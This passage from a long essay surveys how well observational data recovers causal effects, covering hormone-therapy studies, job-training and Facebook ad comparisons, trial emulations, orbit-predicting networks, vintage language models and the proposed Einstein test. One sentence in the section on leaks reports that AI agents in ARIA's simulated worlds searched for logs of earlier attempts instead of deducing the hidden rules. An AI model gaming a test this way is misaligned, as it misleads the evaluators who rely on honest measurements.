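The best-known disagreement concerns hormones taken after menopause. In the Nurses' Health Study, American nurses filled in a questionnaire every two years. Grodstein, Manson and colleagues (2000), in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*, followed 70,533 of them for up to 20 years and counted 1,258 heart attacks and deaths from heart disease. Nurses on hormones had 0.54 times the risk of nurses of the same age who had never taken them. The users were also leaner and smoked less. Adjusting for these differences and other risk factors raised the ratio to 0.61, and adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it only to 0.64. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis that pooled other studies and found a similar ratio, 0.66, for pills that combine oestrogen with progestin.

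The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to a combined estrogen and progestin pill or a placebo. It stopped the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the pill seemed to do more harm than good. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reported that women on the pill had 1.29 times the risk of heart disease, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.63. That is about seven extra cases a year for every 10,000 women. The nurses' records were wrong about heart disease but close to the trial on stroke. They linked combined pills to 1.45 times the risk of stroke, and the trial found 1.41.

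Part of the explanation is that the women in the trial tended to start hormones later. Two thirds were 60 or older, so many started long after menopause, while more of the nurses started soon after it. Grodstein and colleagues also misclassified some nurses, because they went by what each one was taking at the start of each two-year period. A nurse who began hormones in March and had a heart attack in June, before her next questionnaire, counted as a non-user. If hormones are most dangerous soon after a woman starts them, this method attributes some new users' heart attacks to non-users. The women it counts as users are then mostly those who have already got through the most dangerous months.

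Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalyzed the nurses' records as a series of trials. In each one they compared women who had just started hormones with women who hadn't, and kept every woman in her original group even if she later stopped or started taking them. The risk ratio was 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 over the whole follow-up. It was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others. The original estimate for combined pills, 0.64, was 3.8 standard errors from the randomized trial's 1.29. The new estimate of 0.96 is 1.9 standard errors away, so chance could just about explain the remaining difference.

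The reanalysis needed no new experiment, but Hernán and colleagues already knew the trial's result. Earlier researchers had missed the danger in healthy women despite a strong hint from a 1998 trial, which found a higher risk in the first year of treatment among women who already had heart disease. Some researchers then re-examined their observational data and found the same early rise in women with heart disease, but not in healthy women. Grodstein and colleagues even reported a ratio of 0.40 for the newest users, based on nine cases, though they acknowledged they could say little about the first months.

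It is still unclear how much the timing of hormone therapy matters. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* (2026) uses the term "timing hypothesis" for the idea, which came from subgroup analyses, that hormones affect women differently soon after menopause.

### A job-training programme

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde deliberately set up such a comparison. During the 1970s, the National Supported Work programme had randomly selected people with very poor job prospects, including former addicts, former offenders and women on welfare, to receive up to a year of training. LaLonde kept the trained group, replaced the randomized control group with people from two national surveys, and checked whether economists' usual methods still gave the right answer.

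*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reports that training raised annual earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women in the experiment LaLonde studied. When survey groups replaced the experimental controls, the estimates mostly failed to match these results. They varied widely and were often large and negative. The groups were very different to begin with. Men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, against $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other. LaLonde's male sample had 297 trained men and 425 controls, while the surveys supplied 15,922 and 2,490 men, so a shortage of comparison data was not the problem.

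In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much better results for 185 of the trained men, whose earnings in 1974 were also on record. They discarded survey respondents who didn't resemble the trainees, and their estimates came close to this group's experimental figure of $1,794. Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with modern methods, some of which use machine learning. They also tried trimmed samples, which keep only people with close counterparts in the other group.

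| Comparison group | Effect in the experiment | Simple difference in earnings | Modern methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger survey | $1,794 | −$8,497 | all positive, several close to the experiment |
| Smaller survey | $1,794 | −$15,204 | from $4 to $2,420 |
| Larger survey, trimmed | $1,911 | $1,483 | centred on the experimental figure |
| Smaller survey, trimmed | $306 | −$1,505 | all negative |

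Trimming brought the methods' estimates closer together, but with the smaller survey the estimates showed a loss where the experiment showed a small gain. The samples were too small to rule out chance as the reason for this difference. In LaLonde's original, larger sample of men, most of the modern estimates were also negative. Agreement between methods is a poor sign that they are right, because they can all omit the same variable.

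An ordinary researcher wouldn't have the experimental results, but can run a placebo test, which estimates an effect that has to be zero. Imbens and Xu estimated the effect of the training on earnings in 1975, before it began. Every method gave a large negative estimate, even with the larger survey, so that survey's close match to the experimental result for later earnings was probably luck. The records covered age, schooling, race, marriage and past work, but not addiction or criminal history, which were among the reasons men entered the programme.

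Imbens and Xu give an example of data that pass the test, a survey of Massachusetts lottery players that recorded six years of earnings before each win. Passing makes an observational estimate more believable, but it can't rule out a hidden difference that affects only later earnings.

### Five thousand facts about each user

LaLonde may have had too little information about each person. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer had far more for *Close Enough?* (2022), which analysed 663 advertising experiments on Facebook with a median of 7.3 million users per experiment. They had over 5,000 facts about each user, such as age, interests, recent purchases and Facebook's estimate of how likely the person was to respond to an ad.

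In each experiment, Facebook withheld the ad from a random control group. The researchers excluded this group and studied only users who were eligible to see the ad, about 77% of whom had seen it. They estimated the ad's lift, the percentage by which it raised the number of people who took some action. To do this, they used deep learning to adjust for differences between users who had seen the ad and users who hadn't. They tried two methods, one that matches users with similar chances of seeing the ad and a newer one called double machine learning.

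| Action | Median lift in the experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method's median estimate of the lift in purchases was nearly five times the experimental median. An advertiser who relied on it could easily pay for ads that lose money.

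The errors come from how Facebook chooses who sees each ad. It holds an auction whenever it could show someone an ad, and favours ads to which that person seems likely to respond. People who see an ad for shoes are therefore more likely to have been planning to buy shoes already. Facebook's estimates of how people will respond change constantly, and it doesn't keep the ones it used in each auction. Gordon and colleagues therefore call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem".

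Testing two methods can't show that every method would fail, but some evidence supports this diagnosis. Gordon and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Tunuguntla had records of individual bids and recovered the experimental effect from observational data. Tunuguntla could get these records only by building a separate system for buying ads.

### Copying trials with insurance records

Drug studies can do better, because doctors and insurers record many of the reasons for a prescription. Wang and Schneeweiss (2023) used three American insurance databases to imitate 32 drug trials in the RCT-DUPLICATE project, reported in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*. For each trial, they selected patients who met its entry rules as far as the records showed, began follow-up when a patient first collected the drug, and matched these patients with others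 who had started a comparison drug. They balanced the groups on more than 100 characteristics and registered each analysis plan before looking at the results.

These are four of the trials. The figures are hazard ratios, which compare how quickly the outcome occurs in the two groups. A value below 1 favours the drug under study.

| Trial | Result of the trial | Records before matching | Records after matching |
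|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| CAROLINA (diabetes) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| IMPACT (lung disease) | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

Matching removed most of the error for LEADER but only about half for SAVOR-TIMI. That trial used a placebo, which no insurer pays for, so the researchers used patients on an older, much cheaper drug as the comparison group. They expected the two groups to differ in wealth, which insurance claims hardly record.

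The records gave the opposite result from the IMPACT trial, but the two may have measured different effects. Patients entering the trial had to stop their existing treatment, which can itself cause a flare-up. Patients in ordinary care rarely change drugs that way.

Across the whole project, the correlation between the trials' results and the database results was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Wang and Schneeweiss split the trials by how closely the records could reproduce their design. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 close imitations and 0.53 for the rest. They made this split after seeing the results, and removing one or two unusual trials could move the overall correlation to between 0.44 and 0.86. They had also picked trials that looked easy to imitate, so these figures are closer to a best case than to an average.

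Two of the 32 imitations were finished before the trial results came out, so they were true forecasts. Both agreed with the trials, but neither was a hard test. For CAROLINA, both methods found little or no difference between two diabetes drugs. The other trial, PRONOUNCE, had a confidence interval from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any forecast would have fallen inside it.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

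*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent review of such imitations, finds weaker agreement. It covers 106 pairs of trials and imitations from 49 studies, including most of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs. The correlation between trial and imitation results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 close imitations. The imitations were almost unbiased on average, with ratios 0.97 times those of the trials. If only chance separated the two kinds of study, about 95% of pairs should differ by less than 1.96 standard errors, but only 79% of all pairs and 87% of the close imitations did.

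*Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* examined 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs and traced much of the disagreement to three design features: starting treatment in hospital, stopping earlier drugs on entry, and a delayed effect. In the larger collection, however, a model based on design features accounted for only about 10% of the variation. Some of the rest is chance, but the larger collection gives less reason than the 29 pairs do to think that researchers know which imitations to trust.

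All the imitations in the 2026 review also came after the trials they imitated had published their results. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier analysis by Hemkens and colleagues of 16 cases in which the observational study came first. Those studies gave mortality estimates about 31% more favourable than the later trials. They also used looser methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much knowing the trial's result helps, but it better reflects the situation of someone who has to act before any trial exists.

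In diet research too, observational studies agree with trials on average but can differ widely in individual cases. *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* (2025) compared 54 pairs of studies. The average ratio between the two kinds of result was 1.00, but the range expected for a new pair was 0.64 to 1.56. If an observational study links a supplement to a 20% lower risk, a trial of the same supplement could plausibly find anything from a 49% reduction to a 25% increase.

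Cancer studies did no better. In *Target trial emulation in oncology* (2026), only 9 of 21 imitations matched their trials in both effect size and statistical significance. The 9 that matched had reproduced a median of 80% of their trials' entry conditions, compared with 52% for the others.

### Errors that better reasoning could remove

The causes of these errors suggest what a superintelligence could do with the same records. It could probably have avoided the nurses' study's mistake about new users, since the questionnaire dates were enough to reveal it. Wang and colleagues describe another error that came from analysis alone. A Swedish study of when to start dialysis matched a trial when it followed patients from a common starting point, while traditional analyses that handled time badly reversed the result. A reasoner that never made such mistakes and ran every available placebo test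 would be a much better observer than most research teams.

A superintelligence would be in a weaker position with the advertising data. If two groups of users look identical in all 5,000 recorded facts but one was already planning to buy, no analysis of those facts can separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the ad. A superintelligence could use what it knew about Facebook's auctions to guess how large the difference was. It could also learn from the 663 experiments how much observational estimates usually exaggerate, and reduce a new estimate accordingly. But this correction would come from experiments, and the effect of any one campaign would still be quite uncertain.

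Background knowledge helps most when the effect is large. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered the objection that some hidden trait, rather than smoking, might cause smokers' lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers. The team showed that a trait could explain the whole difference only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody knew of a plausible candidate.

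The same calculation is much less reassuring for the smaller effects in this section. A harmful trait could fully explain the nurses' ratio of 0.61 if it was dangerous enough and 1.64 times as common among women who had never taken hormones. To explain the ad's apparent 24% increase in purchases, an existing plan to buy would need to be only 1.24 times as common among people who saw the ad.

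## People and AI models given only a fixed record

Scientists who get stuck can usually collect more data, but several tests give the learner only a fixed set. Someone else knows how the data was produced and can check how much the learner worked out. The learners have included internet volunteers, neural networks that predict orbits, and language models whose training data contains almost nothing written after a certain year.

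### Decoding a message

In the summer of 2022, members of an online forum were arguing about whether anyone could do what the physicists do in Yudkowsky's story about the flickering stars. One member made a binary file and presented it as a message from aliens. The others had two weeks to find the process that had generated it, and they found it in two days.

The file held 2,095 numbers of 64 bits each, or about 134,000 bits. The process that generated them starts with the list 1.3, 2.1, −0.5 and works through it from the front. At each step it looks at the next two numbers, x and y. If either has an absolute value above 2, it appends half of x to the list and moves forward one place. Otherwise it appends xy + 1, x − y and y − x, and moves forward two places. The successful solver wrote this as a program of fewer than twenty lines, and its output matched the file exactly.

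Already knowing the file's number format helped the solvers a lot. Each block of eight bytes was a number in the standard floating-point format that nearly every computer uses. Anyone who read the file this way saw values between −4 and 4.2, beginning with tidy decimals, and could fairly easily notice that some numbers were half of earlier ones and that others came in pairs with opposite signs. Many participants complained that real aliens would not use a format from Earth, and the designer later regretted the choice. The designer also admitted that the file recorded every step of the process, whereas a scientist usually has a few measurements from a much larger system.

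The contest is still good evidence that people can find a short hidden rule in raw data without an experiment. It doesn't show that only one rule fits. No number in the file is larger than 4.2, so a program that treated numbers above 5 differently would have produced the same file and can be rejected only because it is longer.

A harder sequel soon followed, again asking people to find the short program behind a file. Its maker expected nobody to succeed and offered to post an easier one later. One reader thought many people had used up their effort on the first file, so the sequel is a poor measure of what they could have done. A short program can also be practically impossible to find. The designer of the first contest pointed out that the task would have been hopeless if the file had been the output of a cryptographic random-number generator.

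*Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media* (Heller, 2018) reports a larger test. In April 2016 Heller, an astronomer, posted 1,902,341 binary digits on Twitter and Facebook, with six questions about the imaginary senders and a deadline in early June. The first solutions arrived the next day. By the deadline Heller had received 66 correct solutions, about half of them fully independent and the rest helped by public discussions. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people tried and gave up.

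Heller designed the message to be easy to read. Its length is 7 × 359 × 757 digits, a product of three primes, so there are only six ways to break it into several equal rows of more than one digit. With 359 digits to a row, it becomes seven pages of 757 rows. Two of the pages list the counting numbers and the primes, and four contain pictures.

The pictures also come with sizes. A header on one page gives the wavelength of the radio signal as 1.6368 × 10³⁴ of the senders' units, and the header above the picture of an alien gives 6.048 × 10³⁴. Anyone who received the signal would know that its wavelength was 66.3 cm, so the alien's height is

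66.3 cm × 6.048 ÷ 1.6368 = 245 cm

The digits alone could not have settled this. A solver also needed either the wavelength, which can be measured only by receiving the signal, or the natural constants Heller used to define the unit, which are measured in laboratories. The watcher of the falling apple had the same difficulty converting pixels to centimetres.

Heller accepts that a truly blind test is impossible on Earth, because senders and solvers share so much knowledge. But shared knowledge doesn't guarantee success. In 1962 the astronomer Frank Drake sent an early message of this kind to nine colleagues and got one answer. An electronics engineer later decoded it from a magazine for amateur code crackers.

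### The law behind an orbit

Planetary orbits are closer to ordinary scientific data because nobody designed them to be read. In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues gave a neural network 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and their large moons. Once the network could predict the motions, they used symbolic regression to search for short formulas that fit the forces it had learned. The search returned Newton's law of gravitation, and the network gave good estimates of the bodies' relative masses.

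Lemos and colleagues built into their network the assumptions that the laws of physics are the same in every place and direction, that force equals mass times acceleration, and that every force has an equal and opposite partner. Newton had supported his laws of motion with experiments, so the network reproduced only the last part of his work, finding the law of gravity.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built much less into their model. They simulated solar systems that obey Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next positions. It predicted them very well, even for solar systems it had not seen before.

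To test whether the model had also learned Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on a small sample of the forces on the planets and had it predict the rest. A model that had learned the law should need very few examples, but this one predicted the forces badly. Symbolic regression on its predictions produced nonsensical laws of gravity that differed between groups of solar systems.

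The data did contain the information. Anyone can estimate a planet's acceleration from three successive positions:

acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) ÷ (time step)²

The results point towards the sun and weaken with the square of the distance. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so positions alone reveal little about the strength of the force on it, but a few example forces from the same orbit are enough to determine its scale. The transformer could have found the answer in its records, unlike the watcher of the two lamps.

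A model trained to predict orbits had no need to learn about forces, because Kepler's ellipses are enough. Someone who has seen part of an ellipse can draw the rest. Vafa and colleagues found similar shortcuts in the board game Othello, where models mainly tracked which moves were legal instead of the whole board. Models that did better on this kind of test were also better at learning new tasks that depended on the underlying rules.

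*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the failure to how Vafa and colleagues represented space. They divided it into cells and gave each its own symbol, so at the start of training the network treated neighbouring cells as no more alike than distant ones, and it never learned a fully accurate map. The follow-up made nearby positions similar from the start and also varied how far back the network could look. The network learned ellipses, as Kepler had, when it could see a long stretch of past positions, and forces, as Newton had, when it could see only a short one.

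The formula for acceleration may explain why a short memory helps. Rearranged, it gives the planet's next position as twice the current one minus the previous one, plus acceleration × (time step)². A network that sees only the last two positions has very little data for fitting an ellipse, so the easiest way to improve its predictions is to learn how the acceleration depends on the planet's position.

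These assumptions are much weaker than the ones Lemos and colleagues used, since they would suit almost any moving object. But the researchers who shortened the network's memory already knew they were looking for a force law. Someone who didn't know this might have kept the version that learned ellipses, which also predicts orbits.

Video adds the problem of identifying the objects. In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated clips of moving and colliding balls. The generators were nearly perfect on new clips like those in training, but did badly when the balls moved at speeds outside the training range, and making the models larger did not solve this. They seemed to copy the most similar training example. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) similarly suggests, without testing the idea, that Google's video generator Veo shows an apple falling because unsupported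 objects in its training videos usually fall, rather than because it models gravity.

### Language models from the past

Modern language models are trained on text about relativity, so researchers can't test whether they could discover it themselves. A vintage language model is trained only on text from before a chosen date. If it produces an idea that was discovered after that date, it presumably worked the idea out.

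Michael Hla built GPT-1900, a language model for physics, in his project Machina Mirabilis. It has 3.29 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and learned from about 22 billion tokens, or word fragments, of text from before 1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes how Hla trained one version further, first on more physics texts and on example physics questions with answers. He then used reinforcement learning to reward good reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, including the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the glow of hot objects, and radioactive decay.

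张 (2026) describes the model's answers in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article that summarises a report in *Nature*. When asked about the photoelectric effect, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it did not develop the idea. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, an important step towards general relativity. Most of its answers failed, and it often just imitated the way physicists of the time wrote.

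The version that Hla describes scored 0.58 on a set of physics problems. Hla doesn't give the scale but says that a later version did better. The score is probably a little high, because it comes from the point in training when the model did best on those problems. The rewards are also a problem, because someone has to know what good reasoning about the photoelectric effect looks like in order to reward it, and each reward passes a little of that knowledge to the model.

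Talkie, a larger vintage model, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether models trained on such text could write programs in Python, a language that appeared about sixty years later. The models saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. They solved far fewer problems than models trained on modern text, though larger vintage models did slightly better than smaller ones. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, talkie made a real but very small inference about something new to it. It saw a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

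Vintage models also do poorly on much easier tasks. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM and compared several models on school science questions. Most questions offer four answers, so guessing gets about 25%. The figures are for the models before any conversational training.

| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Easier questions | Harder questions |
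|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43% | 28% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 56% | 36% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 2019 | 51% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77% | 52% |

On the harder questions, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing. A model that does poorly at school science is very unlikely to discover quantum theory, even if the text of its time implies it.

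Some of the weakness comes from unfamiliar language. Luo and colleagues rewrote part of a test about everyday situations in old-fashioned prose. GPT-1900's score rose from 32% to 36%, while the modern model Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Scanning errors do more damage. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on transcriptions made by people. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to about 70%.

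### Leaks from after the cutoff

A vintage model's discoveries count only if its training data contains no later text, but later text often gets in. Talkie, whose training text should end in 1930, can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he signed. Its answers also include facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in through modern introductions or footnotes in old books, or through documents with the wrong date.

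TypewriterLM's training text was supposed to end in 1913, but the model gave answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to library records, which date a journal by the year it began, so volumes published decades later got past the date filter.

To measure the problem, Luo and colleagues asked each model about historical events and had a modern language model grade the answers. The conversational version of talkie gave some correct information about 53% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of later ones (about 9 of 1,025). It also gave the right year for 34.5% of the earlier events and none of the later ones.

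These leaks are small, but a test of scientific discovery needs an extremely clean record. If one token in a million of talkie's text came from after 1930, that would be 260,000 tokens, enough for a thick textbook. Asking the model about historical events might not reveal a leaked physics book.

Later training is another source of leaks. Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern language models had written freely. For TypewriterLM, they accepted only answers made of words from an old source text, plus a short list of common words such as "the". This rule is much stricter, but modern models still helped write and select some of the training examples.

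Information can also leak from sources other than old books. When ARIA (2026), a British research agency, put AI agents into simulated worlds with hidden rules, some agents looked for logs of earlier attempts instead of working out the rules.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. 张 reports that Hassabis presented this as a test of general AI at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Others had suggested similar tests. *The Einstein Test* (2025) argues that an AI able to reproduce celebrated human discoveries would be a strong sign of superintelligence.

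In May 2026 David Benrimoh and four colleagues proposed a procedure for testing whether an AI system can reproduce a historical breakthrough. Developers first submit their system, and a committee then chooses a breakthrough without telling them in advance. The committee collects everything people knew before the breakthrough and removes anything later. Testers explain the unsolved problem to the system without hinting at the solution. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or better.

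Their system may also ask for experiments, and human assistants supply any result that scientists of the time had or could have obtained. If the assistants say an experiment isn't feasible, the system can design another approach for them to carry out. Success would therefore not show that the original record was enough, so Hassabis's version is the better test of learning from a fixed record.

Formal equivalence is an awkward standard for judging whether a system has rediscovered special relativity. *Henri Poincare Saint Louis Lecture of 1904* (2026) notes that Einstein's 1905 results coincided formally with Lorentz's formulas, although Einstein reached them by a different route. A system given text up to early 1905 could therefore pass by copying Lorentz's formulas, without discovering anything. To prevent that, graders would have to judge the system's explanation.

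General relativity avoids that problem, but 1911 is a generous cutoff. In 1907 Einstein had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, and he published it well before 1911, so a model with a complete record would start with it. The existing vintage models, however, learned mostly from English text, and Einstein published in German, so they may be missing both his early papers and much of the mathematics he used.

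Testers can also give too much away in their questions. Suppose physicists in 1900 knew of 1,000 unexplained observations, and a tester shows the model the three that turned out to matter most. Choosing those three from about 166 million possible sets gives the model about 27 bits of information that no physicist of the time had.

### What the models might lack

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks language models would fail the test even with a perfect record. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction derives consequences from assumptions, induction finds general rules in many examples, and abduction invents an explanation for a surprising fact. Zahavy thinks AI is good at induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but that language models are structurally incapable of the abduction behind general relativity.

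Zahavy thinks an AI model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly deduce the equations of general relativity. It might also avoid a mistake that Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann made around 1913, when they had nearly the right equations but dropped them. They wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak, and Einstein took two more years to return to them.

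Zahavy's case against induction is that the data gave Einstein almost no reason to look for a new theory, since Newton's theory fitted nearly everything. Zahavy fairly points out that a system trying only to compress the data might have explained Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet, as Le Verrier did.

Newton's theory left a coincidence unexplained. It has two kinds of mass, one that resists a push and one that gravity acts on, and by Einstein's time experiments had shown that they agree to about one part in a billion. If they could have differed by any amount up to their own size, such close agreement would provide roughly 30 bits of evidence for a theory in which they have to be equal. But Newton's theory could be kept by adding a rule that they are equal, which might add only a few bits to its description. The data therefore favored a new theory only weakly, but they did contain the clue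 that Einstein started from.

Einstein got from this clue to a principle by imagining someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. Zahavy argues that Einstein relied on a physical sense of falling that a model can't get from text, and proposes a simulated world in which an AI can act, for example by cutting the cable of a lift. The claim about text is less convincing. Einstein had felt lifts and stumbles, but people have also described those sensations in writing, and Zahavy does not show that a description would have been insufficient. The paper also cites 2024 work on language models' trouble with arithmetic, although it notes elsewhere that newer models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

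Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that AI is already creative. They cite an OpenAI model that disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture by combining techniques from two fields of mathematics, and Anthropic's Fable model, which found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. In physics, however, they find that AI has produced new solutions and equations but no new principle or mathematical framework like those behind general relativity.

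They think the missing skill is choosing which question to ask and which strange idea deserves years of work. Good physicists rarely write down how they make these choices, so language models have little to learn from. Training also pushes models towards the consensus, and a revolutionary theory looks wrong to most experts at first. Shalyt and colleagues add that Einstein did not build general relativity from data about Mercury. He did not start from that data, but according to Zahavy's history, the failure to explain Mercury's orbit was among the problems that led him to abandon his 1913 draft.

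Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers who tested the orbit model, takes a middle position. 张 reports that he calls the Erdős result a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, but thinks the AI still combined ideas already in the literature. He would judge an AI's theories by their simplicity and range as well as their accuracy. Newton's law is better than a set of ellipses by that standard, even where both predict the same orbits.

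Vintage models could help settle the disagreement. If one trained on text up to 1906 produced the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, without any simulated world, Zahavy would be wrong. If it produced the idea many times but never developed it, Shalyt and colleagues would have a strong case. GPT-1900's remark about pulses of light fits their account slightly better, since the model produced a promising idea and did not develop it. But a single answer from a weak model that may have had hints is very little evidence.

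Shalyt and colleagues support the 1911 test and also suggest artificial worlds with hidden laws, where the answer cannot be found in any old book. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) attempts to test the strongest current models in invented settings. If AI could find simple laws in artificial worlds and rediscover old theories, but found no comparable new ones in the real world, Shalyt and colleagues would suspect that physics itself was part of the problem, because the remaining theories might be too complicated or impossible to test.

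### How small the vintage models are

The vintage models are tiny by the standards of late 2026. The leading companies mostly keep their models' sizes secret, but even in 2024, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Computation, compared with GPT-1900 |
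|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 1 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | about 47 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | about 87,000 |

Talkie has eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, but scores about the same on the test of everyday situations. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were already training a successor at the level of GPT-3, which came out in 2020. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would still be far weaker than the systems that disproved Erdős's conjecture. The supply of historical text is limited, and a 1911 cutoff would leave less of it than a 1930 cutoff.

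The failures so far therefore can't show that the text of 1900 or 1911 was insufficient. A person who read eight hours a day for 20 years, at 250 words a minute, would read nearly 900 million words, which is less than half a percent of talkie's text. Einstein cannot have read much more than that before 1915, although he could also see and handle things and talk with colleagues. A better reasoner might learn far more from old books than models do with today's training methods.

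A success would be more informative if the testers could rule out leaks and hints, because it would show that the written record of the time was enough for at least one reasoner to reach the theory. But that record includes Michelson and Morley's measurements of light and precise comparisons of inertial and gravitational mass, so the model would have learned partly from other people's experiments.

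## Learning by watching compared with learning by testing

The vintage models had no control over what they read. Other researchers have given the same problem to both learners who can only watch a system and learners who can also change it, which shows how much intervening helps. The earliest of these studies were on people.

### People who watch and people who intervene

In *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions* (2003), Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues found that people were better at working out what causes what in a small system when they could intervene, even though they could do so only once, on a single variable.

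Lagnado and Sloman (2002), in *Learning Causal Structure*, asked 33 students to imagine testing a rocket. The true model was a chain in which high temperature caused high pressure 80% of the time, and high pressure launched the rocket 80% of the time. Neither effect happened without its cause. The students had to pick the right model from five, so a guess had a 20% chance of being correct. In the watching task, they saw the results of 50 tests.

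| Temperature | Pressure | Launch | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Yes | 16 |
| High | High | No | 4 |
| High | Low | No | 5 |
| Low | Low | No | 25 |

In the other task, the students ran 50 tests themselves and set either the temperature or the pressure each time. Every student did both tasks, with a different cover story for each.

Participants did badly after both watching and intervening. The published test statistics imply that after watching, about 20 of the 33 chose the collider, a model in which temperature and pressure are unrelated and each affects the launch. After intervening, only nine or ten chose the correct chain. The chain was the most common answer, but the answers as a whole did not differ significantly from what guessing would produce.

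The watchers had more than enough data to reject the collider. If temperature and pressure were unrelated, pressure would have been high in about 10 of the 25 tests at low temperature, but it was high in none of them. The 50 tests favour the chain over the collider by about 30 bits, or more than a billion to one. The records can't rule out another of the five models, in which pressure affects both temperature and launch, but very few watchers chose that one. So the watchers' mistake came from faulty inference rather than the limits of observation.

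Intervening also caused some confusion. Pressure was never high at low temperature unless a student had set it high. But when the researchers asked how likely high pressure was at low temperature, the students' average answer was close to how often they had seen the two together, including the times they had set the pressure themselves. They may have forgotten to discount their own actions, or they may have thought the question was about what they had seen.

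Lagnado and Sloman (2004), in *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, ran four more experiments to find out why intervening helps. Participants who intervened again chose the correct model more often than those who only observed, and two of the experiments ruled out better information as the explanation. The advantage came from timing. Someone who turns a dial and sees a needle move right after can guess that the dial moved the needle, without tracking frequencies. Observers who saw events in the order they happened could use a similar cue, but it can mislead them because a barometer falls before a storm without causing it.

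### The same data, chosen or received

Giving two people identical data, when only one of them chose the tests, separates the effect of choosing a test from the effect of seeing its result. Saito and Shimazaki (2014) did this in *Differences between Observation and Intervention in Causal Learning*, with 24 students and an imaginary tank crossing a minefield. In each of 40 trials, half the students decided whether to fire a missile at the tank and then saw whether the tank blew up. Each of the other students watched a replay of one decision-maker's trials.

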